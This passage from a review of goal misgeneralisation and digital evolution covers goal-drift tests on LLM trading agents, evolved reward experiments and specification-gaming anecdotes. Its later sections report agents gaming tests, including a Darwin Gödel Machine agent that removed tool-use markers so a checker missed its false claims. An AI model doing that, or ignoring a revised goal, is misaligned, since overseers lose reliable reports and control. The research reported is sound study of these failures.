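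The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. They averaged scores over 20 runs. When the goal was stated simply, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. The models drifted from both goals, which a general preference for one of them cannot explain.

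A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, significantly reduced drift in every model. A similar addition to the prompt for minimising emissions had the same effect. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. The effect of the stronger prompt suggests that the high drift scores partly reflect ambiguity about the goal. A human fund manager who received many emails from investors about emissions might also conclude that the investors wanted something besides profit.

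Another test prompted the models to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, for example to make money until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. All the models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context. The result resembles the behavior of the agent that kept collecting keys, but here a means became an end within one run, without further training.

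In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, a strengthened prompt and ten runs per condition. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the original pressure, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

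A harder version gave the models a record in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then continued for ten more. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the models to use the whole budget. It could also be a lack of competence, since these models apparently knew the goal.

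The researchers also changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, from maximising profits to minimising emissions, and left the rest of the context in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. A model's tendency to obey the system prompt over a contradictory user message did not reliably predict whether it would resist drift. For example, Qwen3-235B was relatively good at obeying the system prompt in such conflicts but often drifted.

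These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The experiments also measure how well a model keeps to a given goal, whereas the coin and cheese experiments test which goal an agent learned in training. Neither team varied the models' training, so the results don't show whether more varied training would reduce drift.

### Can behaviour show that an agent has a goal?

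One objection to all of these tests is that behaviour alone cannot show that an agent has a goal. Any sequence of actions maximises some reward, such as a reward for performing exactly those actions. The CoinRun agent may simply have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles.

Shah and colleagues reply by defining goals in terms of behaviour. They count an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent performs the corresponding task well there, even if it has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to achieve it. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one treats a system as a rational agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Arike and colleagues take the same approach and make no claims about what happens inside their models.

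This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the experiments can support. Hubinger and colleagues' argument concerns systems that search for actions using an internal criterion, and a system of habits could misgeneralise without any such search. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate this kind of search. The results support the claim that learned behaviour can competently serve something other than the training objective, which is enough to cause trouble. They are weaker evidence that an agent would find new ways to reach the same end if its usual ones stopped working.

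Langosco and colleagues also propose a statistical test, which compares how well two kinds of explanation account for an agent's path τ. If the agent is pursuing some reward R, the probability of the path is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the probability assigned to R in advance. A similar sum gives the probability of the path under policies that react to their surroundings without pursuing a reward. In a 20-by-20 grid, the researchers allowed only goals of reaching a particular square, and made them all equally likely. This rules out made-to-order rewards that would fit any path. For a path that led directly to the old location of a goal, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the mover was goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random, the probability was about 0.07.

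However, the researchers generated these paths with hand-written rules instead of taking them from trained agents. The comparison was also uneven, because the goal-directed explanation could use the mover's coordinates, while the alternative could use only the type of square in front of the mover. The test can therefore rule out simple reflexes, but not more elaborate habits that depend on location. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the test quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that the prior probabilities are difficult to choose.

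Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level permeable to test whether the agent was trying to reach it. The agent passed through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. This is evidence that the wall was not its goal, but a habit of moving right would produce the same result. The cheese experiment is better evidence of something like a goal, because the agent has to take a different route to the corner in each maze.

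Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward. The learning algorithm trains it alongside an actor, which chooses actions. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The estimates peaked when the agent was touching the wall, but the actor kept going through it. The two components had learned different proxies, so the agent may not have had a single goal. The actor's proxy predicts where the agent goes now, but the critic's could affect what the agent pursues after more training, because the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor.

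## Experiments in which drives and rewards themselves evolve

In the coin and cheese experiments, researchers wrote the reward and then tested what the agent had learned to pursue. In humans, natural selection shaped an inherited system of pleasures and pains, and each person learns from it during life. A few computer experiments include both stages, with selection acting on an inherited source of reward and individuals learning from it in surroundings they have to discover.

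This design comes closest to the human case because an individual's aims can depart from fitness at two stages. Selection may favour a reward that measures something other than fitness, and the individual may then learn a proxy for that reward, as the coin agent did. The design also puts the reward inside the individual, as in animals. Singh and colleagues argue that an animal's reward signals always arise inside its body, for example in the dopamine system, so it is misleading to picture them as coming from outside, like points in a video game. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, likewise describe how individuals may evolve the ability to turn what they sense into their own reinforcement signals.

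### Inherited evaluations

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with food, predators and places to hide, and could move one square at a time. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each agent had two neural networks. An evaluation network scored the agent's situation from its surroundings and energy level, and an action network determined its next move. The genome set the connection strengths of both networks at birth, and only the action network could change after that.

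Agents learned by comparing successive evaluations. For example, if a step north raised the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.6, the learning algorithm made that step more likely in similar situations. If the evaluation fell, it made the step less likely. Each agent therefore learned to approach whatever it was born liking, whether that was food or predators. Ackley and Littman did not score the agents. Those with enough energy could reproduce, by copying their genomes with mutations or by mixing them with a neighbour's, and those that starved or met predators died.

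Ackley and Littman measured the average time to extinction in populations that evolved, learned, or did both. Populations that did both lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Populations that learned without evolving lasted almost as long, even though selection had no chance to build up good evaluations over generations. This weakens the ranking as evidence for the value of evolved drives.

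The original paper also reported no statistical tests and left out many of its settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of population, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps. They also tried agents that used two soft "if-then" rules in place of each neural network. The table gives the average survival time in steps:

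| How agents adapted | Neural networks | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

The ranking is the same as in the original. But adding evolution to learning lengthened the neural agents' survival by only about 60 steps, while switching from networks to rules added about 200. Neural agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random, which survived for 864 steps on average. Perhaps 2,000 steps were too few for selection to have much effect. Because of this limit, the new trials also could not test Ackley and Littman's most interesting observations, which come from much longer runs.

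### Drives that become irrelevant or harmful

In one of those observations, the genes that made food seem good varied little across the population early in a run, while the genes for the agents' inborn movements in response to food varied more. Later the pattern reversed. A gene tends to stay uniform when selection removes its mutants, so this suggests that a liking for food mattered at first and inborn movements mattered later. Once agents approached food from birth, they no longer needed to like it to learn to approach it.

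Biologists call this kind of replacement the Baldwin effect. Learning keeps individuals alive, which gives mutation time to produce an inborn version of what they learned. Mitchell and Forrest illustrate it with a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual has 20 connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings works. Genes fix some connections, and the individual guesses the rest at random, up to 1,000 times. An individual with ten correct connections and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to search, so it succeeds about 62% of the time. With 15 correct and five open, it needs about 32 guesses on average. Individuals that succeed faster have more offspring, so selection can favour each additional correct gene. Without guessing, an individual with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, and evolution never found the solution.

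Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect in Ackley and Littman's world or measured its strength. Still, the gene patterns suggest how a drive can outlast its usefulness. If behaviour no longer depends on the drive, mutations can change the drive with little loss of fitness.

Some of those changes may be harmful. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo explain Ackley and Littman's term "shielding" as a well-adapted inborn action network protecting a badly adapted learning network from selection. Suppose an agent flees from predators by instinct but has inherited an evaluation network that rates them highly. As long as it flees before it can learn anything else, selection does little to remove the bad evaluation. If its descendants lived longer or learned faster, they could learn from the same evaluation to stop fleeing.

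Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and they attribute its eventual extinction partly to shielding. This is a single case, but it shows that good behaviour is a poor guide to the underlying drives, because selection keeps a drive aligned with fitness only to the extent that the drive affects reproduction.

### The best reward for a limited learner

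Ackley and Littman observed which evaluations evolved. Singh and colleagues instead asked which reward selection ought to favour. Their answer depends on the agent A, the set R of rewards it could have, a distribution P of environments, and a fitness function F. Let h(A, r, M) be everything that happens when the agent lives in environment M and learns from reward r. The optimal reward is then

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M ∼ P} [ F( h(A, r, M) ) ]

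Under this formula, the optimal reward is the one that gives the agent the highest average lifetime fitness across many environments. That reward need not resemble fitness. It also depends on the agent, so a different learner may have a different optimal reward in the same environments.

Their simulated animal, which gained fitness only when it was not hungry and could not eat while thirsty, lived on a grid of 36 squares. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions changed from one environment to the next. After a drink, the animal had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one had these values:

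| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal lost an extra 0.04 for every step it was thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered. Some rewards kept animals free of thirst for much more of their lives, but these animals ate too rarely.

The penalty helps because the animal begins life knowing almost nothing. If it happens to drink and then wanders for 50 steps before reaching the food, the chance that it is still not thirsty is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If only eating were rewarded, the animal would seldom discover that drinking is useful, and the higher estimates would have to spread back from the food to the water one step at a time. With the penalty, drinking raises the reward by 0.04 per step for about ten steps, so the animal can learn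 to drink before it learns how drinking relates to eating.

Another comparison points to the limits of the learner. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly, while a fitness-based reward that could give hunger a negative value did better. In an endless life, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which behaviour is best. But the animal's estimates of each action's value start near zero, so an action that brings a small loss then looks worse than untried ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simpler reward did badly because it could not encourage exploration in this way.

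With unlimited experience, the learning algorithm finds the best policy for its reward. So fitness would work as well as any other reward for an animal that lived long enough, gave enough weight to the future and eventually stopped exploring. An animal born with an accurate model of thirst could also work out that it had to drink. Better learning and more inborn knowledge should therefore close the gap between fitness and other rewards. In this experiment, 75,000 steps were not enough to close it, even though Singh and colleagues used the best learning and exploration rates they had tried for each reward.

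A lineage might keep its old drives even as it became better at learning. Improved learning removes the advantage of a thirst penalty over a reward for fitness, but an animal that still has the penalty will get better at avoiding thirst. If its descendants moved to a world where they could eat while thirsty, they might keep making unnecessary trips to the water. Singh and colleagues did not test this, although it would be the natural counterpart to moving the coin.

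### A reward for opening boxes

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues found that the best reward can include something like curiosity. An animal lived with two boxes, and a closed box always contained food. The food escaped unless the animal ate it one step after starting to open the box. In one version, food was available only in the second half of the animal's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did in the first half could raise its fitness directly.

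Singh and colleagues searched more than 54,000 rewards. With the best one, a hungry animal found a half-open box less unpleasant than its usual condition. Animals with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of life and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Animals with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn how boxes worked.

The gap here has a slightly different cause. A longer period without food would not have helped an animal that learned only from changes in fitness, because its fitness did not change during that period. It needed either inborn knowledge that the boxes would later contain food or another reason to open them. The second is probably easier to inherit, and it resembles the way young animals play before their survival depends on the skills involved. However, "curiosity" is too broad a term for this reward, which applies only to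 two boxes.

### When agents can choose whether to reproduce

Ackley and Littman's agents could not refuse to reproduce, since they chose only where to move, and neither could those of Singh and colleagues, who counted meals as fitness. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), agents could decide whether and when to mate. When they learned from a reward based on energy, they lost interest in mating, presumably because it brought them no energy.

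Energy is a plausible drive for an agent that reproduces automatically once it is well fed. But when mating became a separate decision, learning worked against evolution by reducing mating, on which the agents' lineage depended. This is closer to the example of contraception than the thirst experiment is. Griffioen and colleagues solved the problem by adding a reward that was always positive for mating. Because they supplied this reward themselves, the result shows why selection might favour pleasure in mating, but not that such a pleasure would evolve in time.

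Researchers have since looked for ways to find rewards without testing every candidate. Some have evolved reward functions as small computer programs. Others have adjusted a reward by calculating how a small change in it would affect fitness, which requires a differentiable equation for fitness. In games where individual and collective interests conflict, researchers have evolved a small neural network whose output is added to an agent's ordinary reward. All these methods keep the slow search for a reward separate from the fast learning that uses it.

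Another approach lets individuals revise their own reward functions as they learn. In a simulated ecosystem, a population with this ability abandoned a behaviour that it had initially found rewarding but that turned out to be harmful. This was a form of goal drift, and it helped because, with fixed rewards, the problem would have persisted until selection corrected it.

### Whether variety produces broader drives

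Singh and colleagues varied the layout of their worlds but kept the rules the same. The best reward reflected what all the worlds had in common, such as the usefulness of water, and each animal learned for itself where the water was. Some such variety is probably necessary for drives to matter. If food and water were always in the same corners, selection could make the route innate, as it apparently did with the approach to food in Ackley and Littman's world. When the route differs in every life, an animal has to learn it, and selection continues to act on whatever guides the learning.

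Varying the rules could have a different effect. Suppose a thirst penalty adds 3,000 units of lifetime fitness in worlds where thirst prevents eating and subtracts 1,000 in worlds where it does not. If q is the share of worlds where thirst prevents eating, the average gain is 3,000q − 1,000(1 − q), which is positive when q is above one quarter. The best single reward could then include a thirst penalty even if it is harmful in most worlds. If q were below one quarter, the penalty would disappear and the reward would move closer to fitness. If the animal could tell the two kinds of world apart, the best reward might be more complicated and penalise thirst only where it prevents eating.

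More varied environments need not make drives broader or match them more closely to fitness. A broad drive, such as a liking for unfamiliar things, would help if exploration were useful under many different rules. But neither Ackley and Littman nor Singh and colleagues compared the drives favoured by a narrow range of environments with those favoured by a wide range. Such a comparison would have to keep the learner and its lifespan the same, since both affect which reward is best.

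The framework may also understate how far drives can depart from fitness. Singh and colleagues searched a list of rewards exhaustively and chose the best one, whereas an evolving population may never reach the best reward, or may lose it when selection weakens. Their list was also short, and every reward on it depended on a few conditions, such as hunger, thirst or an open box, that the researchers considered relevant. Ackley and Littman's agents had a wider range of possible likes and dislikes, but a direct desire for descendants could not have evolved, because their evaluation networks received information about their surroundings and their own state, not about how many descendants they had. The absence of that desire is therefore not evidence that selection disfavours it. The hungry-thirsty experiment is more informative, because rewards based only on fitness were among the candidates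 and still did worse than the best reward.

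## Reports of solutions the experimenters did not expect

Researchers designed the experiments on evolved drives to study how an individual's aims can depart from fitness. But most surprises in digital evolution arise by accident, when a program earns a high score in a way nobody had considered. For years, researchers mostly shared these surprises by word of mouth. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes.

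These anecdotes show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what they selected for. They may be right, but this is a judgement from experience, and counting published stories cannot confirm it. They also warn about hindsight bias, since an outcome often looks predictable once someone has explained it.

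### Mis-stated objectives

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He hoped they would crawl or walk, so he rewarded average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. If a 10-metre tower topples while its base stays in place, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over the trial. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. Falling was easier to evolve than walking because it takes only height and no joint coordination. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

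Peter Krcah also had to correct his objective when he tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced towers that stood still. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold.

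Charles Ofria's organisms behaved differently when he tested them. Like those in Avida, they replicated faster if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how populations withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to block mutations that sped up replication. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

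The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. A mutant that happened to stop on those inputs passed the test, then replicated faster than its rivals in the main environment. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task later. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

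The organisms did not need to be aware of a test to do this, although it looks like deception. Ofria's procedure removed organisms that replicated faster in the test, when he wanted to remove those that did so in the main environment.

In another case, a lack of variation caused the problem. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible every generation, so a network could not inherit the answer. Yet some networks scored highly even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. As with the coin in CoinRun, varying one feature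 of the environment did not help while the feature that agents could exploit stayed fixed.

An algorithm that generates its own environments can also have a mis-stated objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, describes an attempt to use PAIRED for robot control. PAIRED's estimate of regret makes sense only if both agents face the same challenge. In this version, an adversary could change the forces on a robot during a trial. It appeared to apply stronger forces to the agent whose failures raised the estimate and to make the task easier for the other. The estimated regret rose, but the training did not work. The researchers never fully established how the adversary distinguished between the two agents.

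### Faults in the simulator

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a quick stop that put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The evolved programs applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so the numbers rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress. Feldt's objective was reasonable, but the simulator calculated it incorrectly.

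Sims had a similar problem when he evolved swimmers. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors accumulated when body parts moved quickly. Creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies could gain energy from these errors and travel at unrealistic speeds.

Dharna and colleagues point out that a bad objective can be hard to distinguish from a faulty environment, because the two together define the task. In one of their examples, reinforcement learning agents that were supposed to win battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which they had control. The game's own fairly competent program then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have called the same behaviour a flaw in the reward rather than the environment.

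### Valid solutions that nobody had considered

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after being damaged. They classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find the fastest gait of each kind. They assumed that a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground was impossible, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

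In an experiment by Laura Grabowski and colleagues, digital organisms earned fitness by following a trail of nutrients and lost it by stepping off. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step past the end. In one run, an organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. The solution was ingenious but not general, since a counter set to a fixed number of steps would presumably fail on a trail of another length.

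The researchers had not thought of these two solutions, whereas in the cases with mis-stated objectives or simulator faults, they rewarded something other than what they wanted. None of the cases alone shows an agent with a goal of its own. Falling over raised the measured speed, and stopping during the test helped an organism leave descendants, so selection favoured both behaviours. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct but the agent pursues something else.

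### Hide-and-seek

A single reinforcement learning run can produce both valid solutions that surprise the experimenters and exploits of the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that competing agents create for one another as their strategies change.

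Each team had one to three players. The world contained three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms in random positions. Players could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each time step, hiders earned 1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned reward. The only other term in the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so players earned nothing for touching boxes or ramps.

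At first, hiders ran away and seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. About 75 million games later, seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Within another 10 million games, hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelters.

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But after about 380 million games in total, seekers began to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let players move themselves without touching the ground, and a box moved with the player holding it. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

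The shelters and ramps were valid solutions, while surfing depended on unrealistic physics. Hiders also found faults in the simulation. Dharna and colleagues report that in early versions, which had no boundary, hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, hiders learned to remove ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall.

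All this behaviour served the visibility reward, so it gives no reason to think that the players had learned a different goal. There is some evidence that variation helped produce it. When Baker and colleagues made the layouts and objects less random, fewer of the six stages appeared, and hiders sometimes ended up just carrying boxes as shields. Variation was not enough on its own, since training also failed when the learning algorithm used too little experience for each update.

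Baker and colleagues tested whether the players had acquired general skills by training them further on five new tasks with the same controls and kinds of objects. They compared these players with agents trained from scratch and with agents that had first been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek players |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
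| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Move boxes onto marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Predict how many boxes went each way behind a wall | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

Baker and colleagues call these results mixed. The shelter result is especially disappointing because hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. They suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of what they had learned to be reused separately, and suggest that agents might learn more reusable skills if they had to apply them in more contexts. The six stages therefore show that play grew more complex within one game, but they are only weak evidence of generality.

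### Programs that game their tests

Evolution can also exploit faults in software tests. GenProg, an older system in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the faulty test gave perfect scores to that candidate and its competitors.

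Newer systems use a language model to write the changes instead of making them at random. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. Two of four early runs received the same score as keeping everything. The evolved program had made no real selection, and the scoring code did not check whether it stayed within the limit.

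*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent then edits its own code to produce a new version. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%.

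In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, for example to run tests. An agent's code recorded special markers whenever it really used a tool. A model making a false claim tended to imitate these markers in its own text, so a checking program searched the text for them. An agent could score up to 2 on each of three tasks. One version averaged 1.67 by actually reducing false claims. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it still made false claims. It had removed the markers from its code, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking program could no longer detect the false claims.

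This change may not have been a deliberate attempt to cheat. The agent could not see the checking program, and the new format in which its code recorded tool use could have been the result of a clumsy reorganisation. But Zhang and colleagues also found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking program, which suggests that agents can use information about how they are scored. The researchers give no figures for this comparison.

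A false score can do lasting damage in an evolutionary system because high-scoring candidates become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore uses a second agent to inspect each candidate's code and stops suspected cheats from reproducing. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe an agent that checks the set-up for known ways to game the score before a long run of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs.

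More capable search can also expose faults that earlier methods missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. Its training reward included a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. It succeeded 40% of the time by eating a monster that causes hallucinations and waiting until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a system will go outside its intended limits if it can achieve its goal that way. Their cases show that some systems do this, but a collection of surprising cases cannot show that all such systems will.

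Such a collection also cannot show that diverse environments cause surprises, since some surprises occurred with little variety. Sims's creatures fell over on plain ground, and the agent that removed its markers faced only three tasks. Measuring how often surprises occur requires a fixed set of tests, such as *EvilGenie* (2025), which gives language models programming problems modified to make cheating possible and records how often they cheat. To measure the effect of diversity, researchers would have to give such a test to agents whose training differed only in variety.

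## How closely the experiments resemble biological evolution

A digital experiment is evidence about biology if the features of evolution that produced its result are also present in organisms. A useful comparison is a bacterial experiment by Richard Lenski, who also led the 2003 Avida study. In 1988, his group founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single cell. Every day they transfer 1% of each population to fresh liquid in which glucose is the only food the ancestor could use. *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (Parke, 2014) reports that the populations passed 50,000 generations in 2010. The table compares these populations with three of the computer systems.

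| | Lenski's bacteria | Avida (2003) | POET | XLand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Cells copy their DNA, without sex | Programs copy their code, without sex | The algorithm copies networks between courses | New agents imitate the best earlier agent |
| Random change | About 0.001 mutations per genome per generation at first | About 0.225 per copy of the ancestor | 512 altered copies guide each update | Small changes to training settings |
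| Population | 5 million to 500 million | 3,600 | One walker per course | Several agents |
| Length | Over 50,000 generations | About 16,000 generations | Up to 60,000 iterations (Enhanced POET) | Five generations, each with long training |
| Who sets the rewards | Nobody, though researchers choose the food | Researchers reward nine functions | Researchers score movement | Researchers write the rules and a program generates goals |
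| Effect on surroundings | Cells release by-products | Offspring replace neighbours | Walkers' scores affect which courses stay | Players move objects until the episode ends |
| Learning during life | No | No | No | Some, and much more in AdA |

Unlike humans, none of these four systems has inherited drives that guide learning. Ackley and Littman's agents had them, but lived in a tiny world where populations often died out. None of the four systems includes sexual reproduction either. Lenski and colleagues point out that sex might speed up the evolution of complex features by combining functions from different lineages. On the other hand, asexual organisms can keep a beneficial combination of mutations even when each mutation is harmful alone.

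Another difference is that evolution shaped the processes that turn genes into traits, such as protein folding and embryonic development, whereas people designed the corresponding rules in Avida. For *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (2017), Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues had to draw about 1.5 billion random genomes to find 1,000 that could copy themselves, and none of these performed a logic function. Still, Avida genomes share important properties with natural ones. Many mutations leave an organism's functions unchanged, and the effect of a mutation often depends on the rest of the genome. Two organisms can even perform the same functions with genomes that differ at every position. These similarities make Avida less arbitrary than it might seem, but they don't show that useful mutations are as common in Avida as in nature.

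The difference in mutation rates matters for one of the best-known results from the 2003 experiment, in which EQU sometimes depended on a mutation that was harmful when it arose. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain that a mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s survives for about 1/s generations, during which a second mutation can rescue it. In a population of N organisms, a particular pair with mutation rates µ₁ and µ₂ should therefore arise about

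N µ₁ µ₂ / s

times per generation. In Avida, the chance of replacing one particular instruction with another particular one is 0.0001 per copy. If the first mutation halves fitness, a population of 3,600 should produce a given pair about once in 14,000 generations, which is roughly the length of a run. For E. coli, the chance of one particular change to one DNA letter is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Even 500 million cells would produce a given pair only about once in 200 billion generations.

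A bacterial genome has many more possible pairs, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Barton and Zuidema also mention real cases, such as folded RNA molecules in which a change at one position makes a change at the paired position useful. But they think crossing a deep fitness valley in this way is unlikely in most organisms, and they criticise artificial life research for neglecting the population genetics that would have made this clear.

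### Instances of evolution or models of it

Canino-Koning and colleagues call digital organisms "actual instantiations of evolution" on an artificial substrate. The organisms copy themselves, inherit mutations and compete, and nobody arranges the outcome. *The effect of natural selection on the performance of maximum parsimony* makes the same claim, but concedes that Avida, like any simulation, has a credibility gap because its data may not closely resemble data from nature.

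Pennock, who co-authored the 2003 paper with Lenski, argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that digital evolution simulates organic evolution in one sense and is an instance of evolution in another. His reason is that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits others, and the researcher's purpose determines which properties are relevant. For example, a researcher asking whether selection can build a complex function from simpler ones can treat Avida as a case of selection doing so, but one asking how long eyes took to evolve needs a model with realistic genes, mutation rates and populations.

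Talbott (2008), in *Digital Evolution?*, finds this kind of generality empty. He accepts that variation, inheritance and selection occur in life, but thinks everything interesting depends on how organisms vary, what they inherit and how selection acts. An Avida researcher can make a population thrive or die by changing a parameter, and Talbott sees no effort to match such parameters to living things. Christoph Adami, another co-author of the 2003 paper, replied that science exists to make predictions and needs abstraction to do so. Talbott answered that he doesn't object to abstraction as long as observation constrains it.

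The calculation for paired mutations supports Talbott's point about quantities. But he goes too far in suggesting that abstract results are unlikely to help us understand real organisms. The same abstract process can occur in very different materials, and researchers can check whether it has the same consequences in each.

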